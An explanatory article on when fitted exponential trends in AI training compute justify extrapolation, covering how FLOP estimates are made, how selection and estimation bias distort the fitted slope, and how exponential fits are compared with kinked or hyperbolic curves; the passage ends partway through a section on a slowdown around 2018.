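# When fitted exponential trends in AI training compute justify extrapolation

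## What training compute is and what it means to extrapolate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The largest known training run of 2025 used about a billion times as many operations as a landmark model of 2012, and growth in between was roughly exponential. To predict how large the models of 2028 or 2030 will be, forecasters often fit a trend line to this record and extend it. Whether that is justified depends partly on the data and partly on how much a forecaster must know about why something grows before predicting that it will keep growing, a question that isn't specific to AI.

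### The quantity and its unit

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers in a format called floating point, and each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Unless a source states otherwise, a model's training compute is the number of FLOPs in its final training run, excluding earlier experiments and the computing later used to answer users.

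FLOP is an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (written FLOP/s or, confusingly, FLOPS). A cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, performs 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, estimates that training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Its estimates for OpenAI's language models are 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 (2020) and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (2023). The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years, so training Grok 4 would take that laptop about 15 million years.

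Forecasters care about training compute because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models' performance to larger scale. Lawmakers also use training compute. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless shown otherwise.

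But the link between compute and capability has weakened, so forecasting training compute is not enough to forecast what models will be able to do. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and Epoch AI considers it a reasonable proxy for capability at that time. Developers now rely more on later training stages and synthetic data, which can raise capability without a larger pre-training run. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP, less than a fifth of Grok 4's total, according to figures from the company's chief science officer reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

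### Exponential growth on a logarithmic chart

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If C₀ is the compute of the largest run today and g the yearly growth factor, the largest run t years from now takes

C(t) = C₀ × g^t.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) stresses that each doubling adds as much as all previous growth combined. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the last step adds 8, which is the level already reached. This makes continued growth more demanding than a smooth curve suggests. For a trend that doubles every five months to continue, developers must add as much compute to the largest training run in the next five months as it had gained in all earlier years.

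An ordinary chart is nearly useless for such a series. If Grok 4's bar stands one metre tall, GPT-4's reaches about four centimetres, GPT-3's a little over half a millimetre, and AlexNet's one nanometre. Analysts therefore plot the logarithm. On Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, a running chart of the largest known model, each unit of height stands for a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. AlexNet would sit at 17.7 on that scale, GPT-3 at 23.5, GPT-4 at 25.3 and Grok 4 at 26.7. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

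log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope log₁₀ g. To fit a straight line to the logarithms (a log-linear fit) is thus to fit an exponential to the original numbers. The price of this convenience is that large misses look small. A model that lands half a unit above the line took about three times the compute that the line implied, and somebody had to find the chips for it.

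People report the slope as growth per year, orders of magnitude per year, or a doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the current growth rate for frontier language models, meaning the few largest at the time of release, at a factor of 5 per year. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.7, so this is 0.7 orders of magnitude per year. For a yearly growth factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, which is 5.2 months when g = 5. As a rough check, Grok 4 used 9.0 orders of magnitude more training compute than AlexNet and came out 12.8 years later, which is also 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, although two hand-picked models would be poor evidence by themselves.

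| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 7.6× |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 1,024× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125× |
| 11.5× | 3.4 months | 1.06 | about 200,000× |

Each of these rates is at or near a published estimate. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found a doubling time of about 21 months between 1952 and 2010, close to the top row. The bottom row matches the 3.4 months that Amodei and Hernandez reported for 2012 to 2018. The two middle rows deserve the most attention because the small difference between doubling times of 6.0 and 5.2 months changes projected growth over five years by a factor of about three.

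### What an extrapolation can claim

To extrapolate is to carry the fitted line past its last data point. Forecasters read statements of quite different strength off the same line.

The most modest extrapolation is that some later year's largest training run will use more compute than today's. Better chips could make this true almost by themselves. Based on figures in Epoch AI's dashboard, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so a developer with a flat budget could still train a model with about 50% more compute every year. The claim would hold even if growth fell from 5 times a year to 1.5 times.

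The claim that training compute will keep growing *at the same rate* is much stronger than the claim that it will keep growing, because whatever drives the growth must keep expanding in proportion to its own increasing size. Epoch AI found that compute growth for models among the ten largest of their day slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018, and its analysts could not establish why. A 2018 forecast that the old pace would continue would have been wrong, even though compute kept growing.

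Growth in training compute may soon slow in a similar way. Developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI gives economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the longest runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and developers did not make up the difference with more chips, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of the fitted 5.

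The most demanding claim is that growth will hold its rate until a given date. In 2024 Epoch AI thought growth of 4 to 5 times a year would likely persist in the near future "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs", but gave no end date. By November 2026 its dashboard said the trends appeared "set to continue through 2030". With an end date, the claim implies a specific level of compute. Starting from Grok 4, five years of growth at 5 times a year leads to about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in mid-2030. The claim also requires that nothing interrupt the trend before then, and the risk of an interruption accumulates. If a trend has a 10% chance of breaking in any one year, it has a 59% chance of lasting five.

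The fitted line doesn't show when growth will end, so an end date has to come from other knowledge or assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the biggest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they meet limits on electric power and other constraints. How long that takes depends on the growth rate. It would take about six years at the essay's figure of 4.5 times a year, or just over seven at 3.6 times a year.

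### What people mean by a mechanism

Critics of extrapolating from a fitted trend alone often ask for the mechanism behind it. They may mean a breakdown of the growth into its components, a cause of the growth, or a limit on it, and much confusion arises when they ask for one of these and get another.

An accounting breakdown expresses training compute as the number of chips, times the operations per second each chip actually delivers, times the length of the run in seconds. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates do too, and an analyst can work out how much each contributed to the total growth. Epoch AI did this for the largest models and found that the number of chips accounted for about 40% of the growth among the top ten and 48% among the top five.

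Such a breakdown alone is no evidence about the future, because the factors multiply to the total by definition and would have done so even if training compute had stagnated. Extrapolating each factor separately does not help either. When an analyst uses least squares to fit straight lines to the logarithms of a complete set of factors for the same models and dates, the slopes for the factors add up to the slope for total compute, so multiplying the separate forecasts together gives the original forecast. Attributing most of the growth to increased spending has the same limitation. It divides compute into dollars and operations per dollar without explaining why companies spend more each year or whether they will continue to.

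Answering that "why" means identifying a cause that makes a factor grow. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) offers one for the supply of chips. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the semiconductor industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and its factories could easily switch to new designs. AI developers could therefore expand very quickly by using capacity that existed for other purposes.

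An account like this may be wrong, but it has testable implications that a breakdown of the growth lacks. If growth has come from using up spare capacity, it should become harder once that capacity runs out, whatever the fitted line looks like at that point. A forecaster can check how much capacity is left.

A ceiling is a level past which some factor cannot grow, or can grow only much more slowly. Examples are the nine-month limit on training runs and the available electric power. Knowing a ceiling lets a forecaster rule out some extrapolations, but growth may stop before reaching it, since companies could lose interest in larger runs long before they run out of power. A ceiling on one factor also does not always limit total training compute, because a developer who cannot usefully train for longer may still add chips.

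In an epidemic, adding up cases by city is accounting. The cause of the exponential rise is that each patient infects more than one other person, and the number of people still susceptible sets the ceiling. Someone who knows how fast the disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people remain susceptible can say roughly when growth will slow, which even a detailed table of cases by city cannot show. Like contagion, a mechanism in the full sense is an identified process that produces the growth, together with the conditions under which it keeps doing so.

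### The disagreement

Forecasters disagree about whether a good fit is enough to justify extrapolation. Some think a long, steady fit is sufficient unless there is specific evidence against it. Epoch AI recommended its estimate of 4 to 5 times growth a year as a baseline to adopt before considering possible bottlenecks or speed-ups. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that understanding the process is the best basis for a forecast, but argues that anyone without that understanding should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Others regard a fit as a description of a past trend that may end without warning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say extrapolation has worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields such as computer chips, but that it assumes continuity and so cannot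 predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The sharpest disagreements have been about AI capabilities rather than compute. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to data that the evaluation group METR had read as exponential, and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point. Astral Codex Ten ranks that paper first among forecasts that called the levelling-off too early. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's graph does not show how the improvements came about, and that nobody knows whether the curves will continue.

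## How training compute is estimated and which models are counted

Most points on charts of AI training compute are estimates by outside analysts, because developers rarely publish how many operations a training run took. Analysts work out the number from whatever information they can find, then decide which models to include. Mistakes at either step can change the slope of the fitted trend.

### Two ways to count the operations

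One method starts from the model. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, reading a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about 4 FLOP more. For N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

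C ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the 3.1 × 10^23 in Epoch AI's database.

Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N has to be the number of *active* parameters. If one parameter in eight is active, using the total will overstate the compute eightfold.

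The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the same chips, speed and time as the accounting breakdown, but splits the delivered speed into peak speed and utilisation:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend some of the time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a developer runs 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so the run performs

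25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Both calculations are reliable, and can be checked against each other, if the developer publishes the inputs. If it publishes none of them, the analyst has to guess them, and the errors in the guesses multiply.

In the first method, the hard part is estimating N. A commenter under *my picture of the present in ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to work out the size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos from the memory of the Google chips it would plausibly run on. The commenter arrived at about 10 trillion total parameters and at most 1.2 trillion active ones, with a best guess of 800 billion active. Those two figures for active parameters differ by a factor of 1.5, but the resulting compute estimates differ by a factor of about 2.25. This is because developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute increase training data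 roughly in step with parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of N. The number of tokens per parameter is also a guess. With 800 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, the formula gives 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. With 1.2 trillion and 120, it gives 1.0 × 10^27. Another reader asked why the commenter assumed that one parameter in eight is active, when the open model Kimi K2 uses about one in thirty. That ratio would cut the estimate by a factor of 14 if the number of tokens per active parameter stayed the same.

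The second method has its own unknowns. Outsiders may know roughly how many chips a company has without knowing how many of them worked on one model, or for how long. They also need to know the number format. Chips do 8-bit arithmetic faster than 16-bit arithmetic, so the same chips running for the same time can perform very different numbers of FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates of this kind on LessWrong, put the difference at a factor of 2 on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 on the new Rubin generation, in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. (The first method avoids this problem, because parameters times tokens comes out the same in any format.)

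Say an analyst knows the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed implied by the format only to within a factor of 2 each, and utilisation to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they typically combine to a factor of about 3.5. If they are all in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 12.

### What the total leaves out

Epoch AI counts a model's training compute as the sum of the compute used for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which is everything done to the model afterward. It leaves out compute used for supporting work, such as generating synthetic data.

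The sum includes reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. The model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The 6 × N × D rule doesn't apply directly here. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token, including attempts the developer discards, and outsiders seldom know how many of those there were. The amounts are fairly clear for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Epoch AI lists its V3 model at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and R1, the reasoning model built on V3, at 4.0 × 10^24, so the extra training added about 18%. OpenAI's o1 was probably based on GPT-4o, and its extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

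Those shares were small, but in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, a stage that uses 10% as much compute as pre-training would match it within five months. The pace could hardly have lasted, since even the slower rate multiplies compute by about 250 in a year. While it lasted, analysts could get different growth rates from the same models depending on whether they counted post-training.

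Compute for distilled models is harder to count. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs. Training the student can take very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI's database lists the student Llama 4 Maverick at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25, about 24 times as much, and the student's total includes none of the teacher's compute. Leaving it out avoids counting the same operations several times when one teacher has several students, but the student's total then badly understates the compute needed to produce that student from scratch.

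Synthetic data raises a similar problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained heavily on text written by other models, generating that text came to about 25% of the pre-training budget. Developers also use compute to run reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI points out that regulators' compute measures don't count any of this compute.

The largest omission may be the experiments before the final run, when a developer trains many smaller models to find out what works. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. A company could therefore hold its largest training run at a constant size for years while its total use of compute kept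 growing.

### Which models get onto the chart

Epoch AI's database covers more than 2,700 models. For its main trend, Epoch AI keeps only notable models released since 2010 and drops those without a release date or a compute estimate, which leaves 428. A log-linear fit to these models gives training compute growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2, although the headline above the same chart gives 4.4.

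Because notability depends on things like citations and use, the 428 models include some very small ones. In 2023 alone, training compute ranges over nine orders of magnitude, from 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP for PeptideBERT, a biology model, to 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Release date explains only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Some entries also overlap. Google's PaLM, U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva are listed separately at 2.5 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP each, but nearly all of that compute comes from one pre-training run counted four times. The database therefore has fewer than 428 independent data points, and the true uncertainty is somewhat wider than the interval.

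Dropping models without a compute estimate can bias the data because those models are not a random sample. The list runs to September 2025, yet it has no Gemini language model after 1.5 Pro, no Claude after 3.7 Sonnet, and no GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4 is the only listed model released after February 2025 that is above 10^26 FLOP, so the data on the frontier in that period depend heavily on one company.

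Analysts studying the frontier usually apply a stricter rule, keeping only models that were among the ten largest by training compute when released. This excludes PeptideBERT, but it selects models by the same quantity the analyst then fits. After Grok 4's release, the tenth-largest model in Epoch AI's data had used 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max followed two months later with an estimated 1.5 × 10^25, so it doesn't qualify. If every developer moved to smaller runs, a chart of the top ten would gain no new points and so would show no decline.

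The effect is easiest to see under the strictest version of the rule, which keeps only record-breaking runs. If the largest run of the year grows tenfold annually through year four, and the largest runs in years five and six are each a tenth of the record, the rule keeps only the first four points. An exponential trend fitted to those points gives growth of 10 times a year, while one fitted to the largest run from each of the six years gives 2.5 times a year.

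A top-ten list may still include a model trained with less compute than its developer's previous one, as GPT-5 was after GPT-4.5, and adding that model will lower the fitted trend line. But analysts can include it only if they have a rough estimate of its compute, and companies have little reason to publicize a smaller training run. An analyst who sees a gap at the end of a top-ten chart therefore can't tell whether growth has stalled or companies are disclosing less.

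### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic had not commented publicly until 4 December 2026, when it published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The post replied to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that labs use this measure to set limits on their own progress. It also stated that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used for Claude, and that the models below 10^26 FLOP, some of them far below it, included ones that had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

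Anthropic said "most" models and didn't identify them, so a database can't list any particular model as "below 10^26" on the basis of this statement. The statement covers only released models, and Anthropic also had stronger ones in internal use. It refers to single training runs, including reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted from a later clarification by McCandlish. Nesov reads it as compatible with more than 10^26 FLOP for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5 as well.

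Nesov had to revise estimates for the smaller Opus 4 models, which shows how loosely the public evidence constrained them. The earlier guess was 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or the work of about 50,000 H100 chips using 8-bit arithmetic. Part of the evidence was the price Anthropic charges customers. By assuming a profit margin and a utilisation rate, an analyst can use the price to estimate the computation per token, and therefore the number of active parameters.

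An estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP no longer fitted most Claude models, so Nesov changed several assumptions at once, to 16-bit arithmetic, lower utilisation, 60 tokens per parameter and about 450 billion active parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, the new figures give 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the old estimate, and they correspond to about 25,000 H100s. The same prices had earlier seemed to support the higher estimate.

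The correction also changed Nesov's forecast for Anthropic's next large pre-training run, which the company has postponed to January 2027. Nesov had expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic and now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit, also a reduction by a factor of four. On Rubin chips, the change of number format could account for the whole reduction, with no change in the number of chips.

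Epoch AI had not visibly revised its own estimates by 5 December, the day after the disclosure. A revision would hardly have changed its main trend, because the fit includes none of the models Anthropic was talking about. The newest Claude model in the data used for the fit is 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

It is also unclear how far the lesson extends to other companies. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it has no access to their figures. If Anthropic is right, outsiders who assumed typical efficiency would have overestimated Claude's training compute, but their estimates for OpenAI or Google could still be about right.

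The disclosure matters for regulation as well as forecasting. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Nesov's new estimate for Opus 4, 7 × 10^25 FLOP, falls between the two thresholds. Since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for lowering the American threshold to 10^25, a change McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Kaplan thinks a company may in future be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

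Near a legal threshold, whether a law applies to a model can depend on what counts as training compute. If a training run used 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP and generating its synthetic training data took another 25%, including the data would raise the total to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU includes synthetic data generation in training compute, as Epoch AI notes, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not.

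### Filling a gap with the trend

Anthropic gave no compute figure when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One outside analyst speculated, based on the company's total compute supply, that the model took around 10^27 FLOP. Another commentator noted that this was roughly what the long-run trend predicted. Because the figure is speculative, the match is weak evidence for the trend.

The estimate's agreement with the trend is weak evidence for the trend at best, because the estimate may itself depend on the trend. It started from Anthropic's hardware, but a company's supply of compute only limits how large a training run can be. To estimate the size of an actual run, the analyst has to assume what share of the supply went into one model, and the obvious guide is what developers did in earlier years, when their models were on the trend line. A figure that lands on the line also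 tends to get less scrutiny than one that misses it by a factor of five.

Anthropic's statement doesn't settle the question, because Mythos may well be an exception to "most". Nesov worked through the consequences using a tentative figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, which seems to share its base model with Mythos Preview (Anthropic's chart shows the same pretraining loss for both). If that figure were right, the original guess and the data point that seemed to confirm the trend would both be about three times too high.

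In the extreme case, an analyst has no evidence about a model's compute and fills in the value that the trend predicts. Refitting the trend by least squares then gives the same line as before. In a least-squares fit, the residuals, which are the signed vertical distances between the points and the line, add up to zero, both on their own and when each is multiplied by its date. The filled-in point lies on the old line, so its residual is zero and both sums stay at zero.

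Filling in missing estimates from the fitted trend leaves the line unchanged but makes its slope look more precise. Suppose an analyst has one real estimate per year for 20 years and fills in the next five years from the trend. The standard error of the slope is s / √S, where s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by the number of points minus two, and S is the sum of squared distances of the dates from their average. The filled-in points lie on the line, so they add nothing to the squared residuals, but they raise the divisor from 18 to 23 and S from 665 to 1,300. The standard error therefore falls by 37%. An analyst who forgot where the last five points came from would report a much more precise trend covering five more years, despite having no new information about those years.

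Estimates that rely partly on the trend are more common and harder to spot. Suppose the hardware evidence suggests 10^26 FLOP, the trend predicts 10^27, and a cautious analyst picks the midpoint on a log scale, 3.2 × 10^26. That may be a sensible best guess for the individual model, but using it to test the trend hides half of the shortfall that the test was supposed to detect. A database can include such estimates and still be used to test the trend if it marks them, so that anyone fitting a trend can leave them out.

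### What estimation errors do to the slope

Epoch AI explicitly assumes that its estimates are unbiased, meaning too high about as often as too low, and that the noise in them doesn't substantially affect the results. The assumption about noise is reasonable for the 428 notable models. Random errors of a factor of three scatter the points around the trend line, but they largely cancel out over hundreds of models spanning fifteen years.

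Random errors in compute estimates don't cancel in a top ten chosen by estimated compute, because models whose estimates are too high are more likely to make the list. If ten models all used the same amount of compute, and each estimate has a random error with a typical size of a factor of three, the largest estimate will on average be about five times too high. If companies become more secretive, the errors and this distortion will both grow, even though each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

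Bias is worse than noise, and its effect depends on whether it changes over time. Suppose the logarithm of true compute follows a + b × t, and the logarithm of each estimate is off by δ. If δ is constant, the fitted line is a + δ + b × t, which is too high or too low but has the right growth rate. For example, estimates that were always four times too high would still give the correct doubling time.

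If the bias grows steadily, so that δ = d × t, the fitted slope is b + d. Secrecy could easily cause this. OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for outsiders to calculate its compute within a few percent, but they estimate the compute of 2026 models from prices and chip deliveries. Suppose true growth is 4 times a year, and estimates were accurate in 2022 but drifted steadily to four times too high by 2026, the size of Nesov's correction. The fitted growth rate is then 4 × 4^(1/4), or about 5.7 times a year, and the doubling time appears to be 4.8 months instead of 6. A forecast for 2031 from that line would be too high by a factor of 23, with a factor of 4 from starting at the wrong level and 5.7 from five years of growth at the wrong rate.

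The error is smaller if only some companies are secretive. If the share of models with overestimated compute rose from zero in 2022 to half in 2026, the fit would show growth of about 4.8 times a year when true growth was 4 times a year. That is close to the 5 times a year that Epoch AI now reports for frontier language models. Nobody has shown that this happened. The fitted line could also rise more slowly than the real frontier, if the companies with the largest training runs disclose nothing and analysts leave their models out.

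## How an exponential is fitted and told apart from other curves

Even with perfect compute estimates, an analyst would still have to decide whether a straight line on a logarithmic chart is the right shape for the data. Fitting the line is routine, but ruling out other shapes is harder, and early data can rarely exclude a curve that levels off later.

### From a list of models to a growth rate

For each model i, let tᵢ be its release date in years and yᵢ the base-10 logarithm of its training compute. A log-linear fit assumes that

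yᵢ = a + b × tᵢ + eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the model's residual. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible, which gives the slope

b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)².

Here t̄ is the average date and ȳ is the average logarithm. The yearly growth factor is g = 10^b. In Epoch AI's main fit to notable models, b is about 0.67, so training compute grows by a factor of 4.7 a year.

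Because of the factor (tᵢ − t̄), models near either end of the period have the most influence on the slope, and models in the middle have almost none. For example, if seven models released a year apart lie exactly on a line with growth of 4 times a year, raising the last model's compute by two orders of magnitude increases the fitted growth to about 6.5 times a year. Raising the first model's compute by the same factor instead reduces it to about 2.4 times a year.

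Analysts often use the bootstrap to put an interval around the slope. They draw models at random from the original list, with replacement, to make a new list of the same length, so some models appear more than once and others drop out. They fit a line to the new list, record the slope, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The range covering the middle 90% of the recorded slopes is the 90% interval.

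Sevilla and colleagues drew 1,000 such samples and also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They chose that range because the two standard ways of estimating compute, from the hardware and from the operations, had differed by about that much on the same papers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The errors are larger when developers publish less. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives 90% ranges of a factor of 3 either way for estimates graded "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative", the group that includes GPT-4.

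A bootstrap interval accounts for chance in which models ended up on the list and, with the extra step, for random errors in the estimates. It doesn't account for the possibility that the trend bends after the last data point, because every resample comes from the same years.

### Uncertainty about a future model

An analyst can know the slope well and still be unable to predict the compute of any one future model closely. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI predicted notable models that it had left out of the fit, with a mean squared error of 3.27. The square root is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so a typical notable model lands a factor of about 64 above or below the trend line. Frontier models, defined here as those among the ten largest when released, stay closer to their own trend line, with a typical error of 0.73 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a little over 5.

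For a single new model released at date t*, the standard error of the forecast is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / S),

where s is the typical residual, n the number of models and S the sum of squared distances of the dates from their average. The 1 under the root stands for the scatter of individual models, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Only the last term grows with distance.

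Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 4.9 to 5.7 a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval). If the average release date in those data was around 2018, uncertainty about the slope alone makes the trend line's value in mid-2030 uncertain by a factor of about 2.6 in either direction. For a single new frontier model, the factor rises to about 19 because individual models also scatter around the line.

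Even that range is too narrow if the deviations from the trend are related. The formula assumes they are independent, but a chip shortage might delay one generation of models and leave all later ones starting from a lower level. A trend with permanent shocks like this is a random walk with drift, and its forecast errors accumulate with each year ahead.

### Three eras in the data up to 2022

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 models released since 1952. They divided the record into three eras, dropped a few models with unusually low compute, and fitted a separate line to each group. The table gives 95% bootstrap intervals.

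| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

The change around 2010 is clear because the doubling time fell to about a quarter of its earlier length. It coincided with the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Whether the large-scale models form a separate group is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the unusually large models by eye, then looked for a statistical threshold that would select the same ones. They acknowledged that the data allowed other interpretations and that they were not confident in the split. When they fitted a single trend to all 98 models from 2010 to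 2022, the doubling time was 5.6 months.

Splitting the data was partly an attempt to reconcile two earlier results. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, based on 15 systems, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months. Three years later, Lyzhov pointed out in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the largest training run had not doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's line would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3.

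The disagreement came mostly from the choice of years. Sevilla and colleagues had about twice as many models as OpenAI from AlexNet to the end of 2017. A single line fitted to them gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's figure.

### Epoch AI's comparison of four curves

By 2024 Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010. That was enough data to test whether another curve fit better than a single exponential, so Epoch compared four curves.

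A simple exponential is one straight line on the logarithmic chart. A kinked exponential is two straight lines that meet at a break point, so the growth rate changes there but the level doesn't jump. A discontinuous exponential also has two lines, but the level can jump between them. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so the curve bends upward on the logarithmic chart and would reach infinity at a finite date.

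A curve with more adjustable parts will almost always pass closer to the points, so closeness alone is a poor way to choose. Epoch AI relied mainly on the Bayesian Information Criterion,

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of models, and L the likelihood, which is higher the more closely the curve matches the data. Lower scores are better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points, so it has to improve the fit by more than that to be worthwhile. By a common rule of thumb, a gap of more than ten points is very strong evidence.

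Epoch AI also used tenfold cross-validation. The analyst splits the AI models into ten groups, fits the curve to nine of them, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. An overly flexible curve tends to predict the left-out group poorly because it has fitted noise in the other nine.

For notable models, no other curve reliably fitted better than the simple exponential, which gave training compute growth of 4.1 times a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). The exponential had the lowest BIC, at 1,352, against 1,355 for the hyperbolic curve, 1,358 for the kinked and 1,361 for the discontinuous. The hyperbolic curve did very slightly better in cross-validation, with a mean squared error of 3.24 against the exponential's 3.27. A separate chi-squared test favoured the kinked curve (p = 0.01), as did the BIC in 42% of the bootstrap samples.

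The result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that growth did not change. In the kinked fit, the break point could lie anywhere between November 2013 and October 2023. The interval for growth after the break ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year, because in some resamples the best break came so late that only a few scattered models remained after it. Epoch AI therefore said it could not rule out an acceleration.

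### The slowdown around 2018

In the same tests on frontier models, a curve with a break around 2018 scored far better than a single exponential, which gave growth of 5.3 times a year. The size of the slowdown depends on two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go. BIC scores in the table are comparable only within a column, because the columns use different data.

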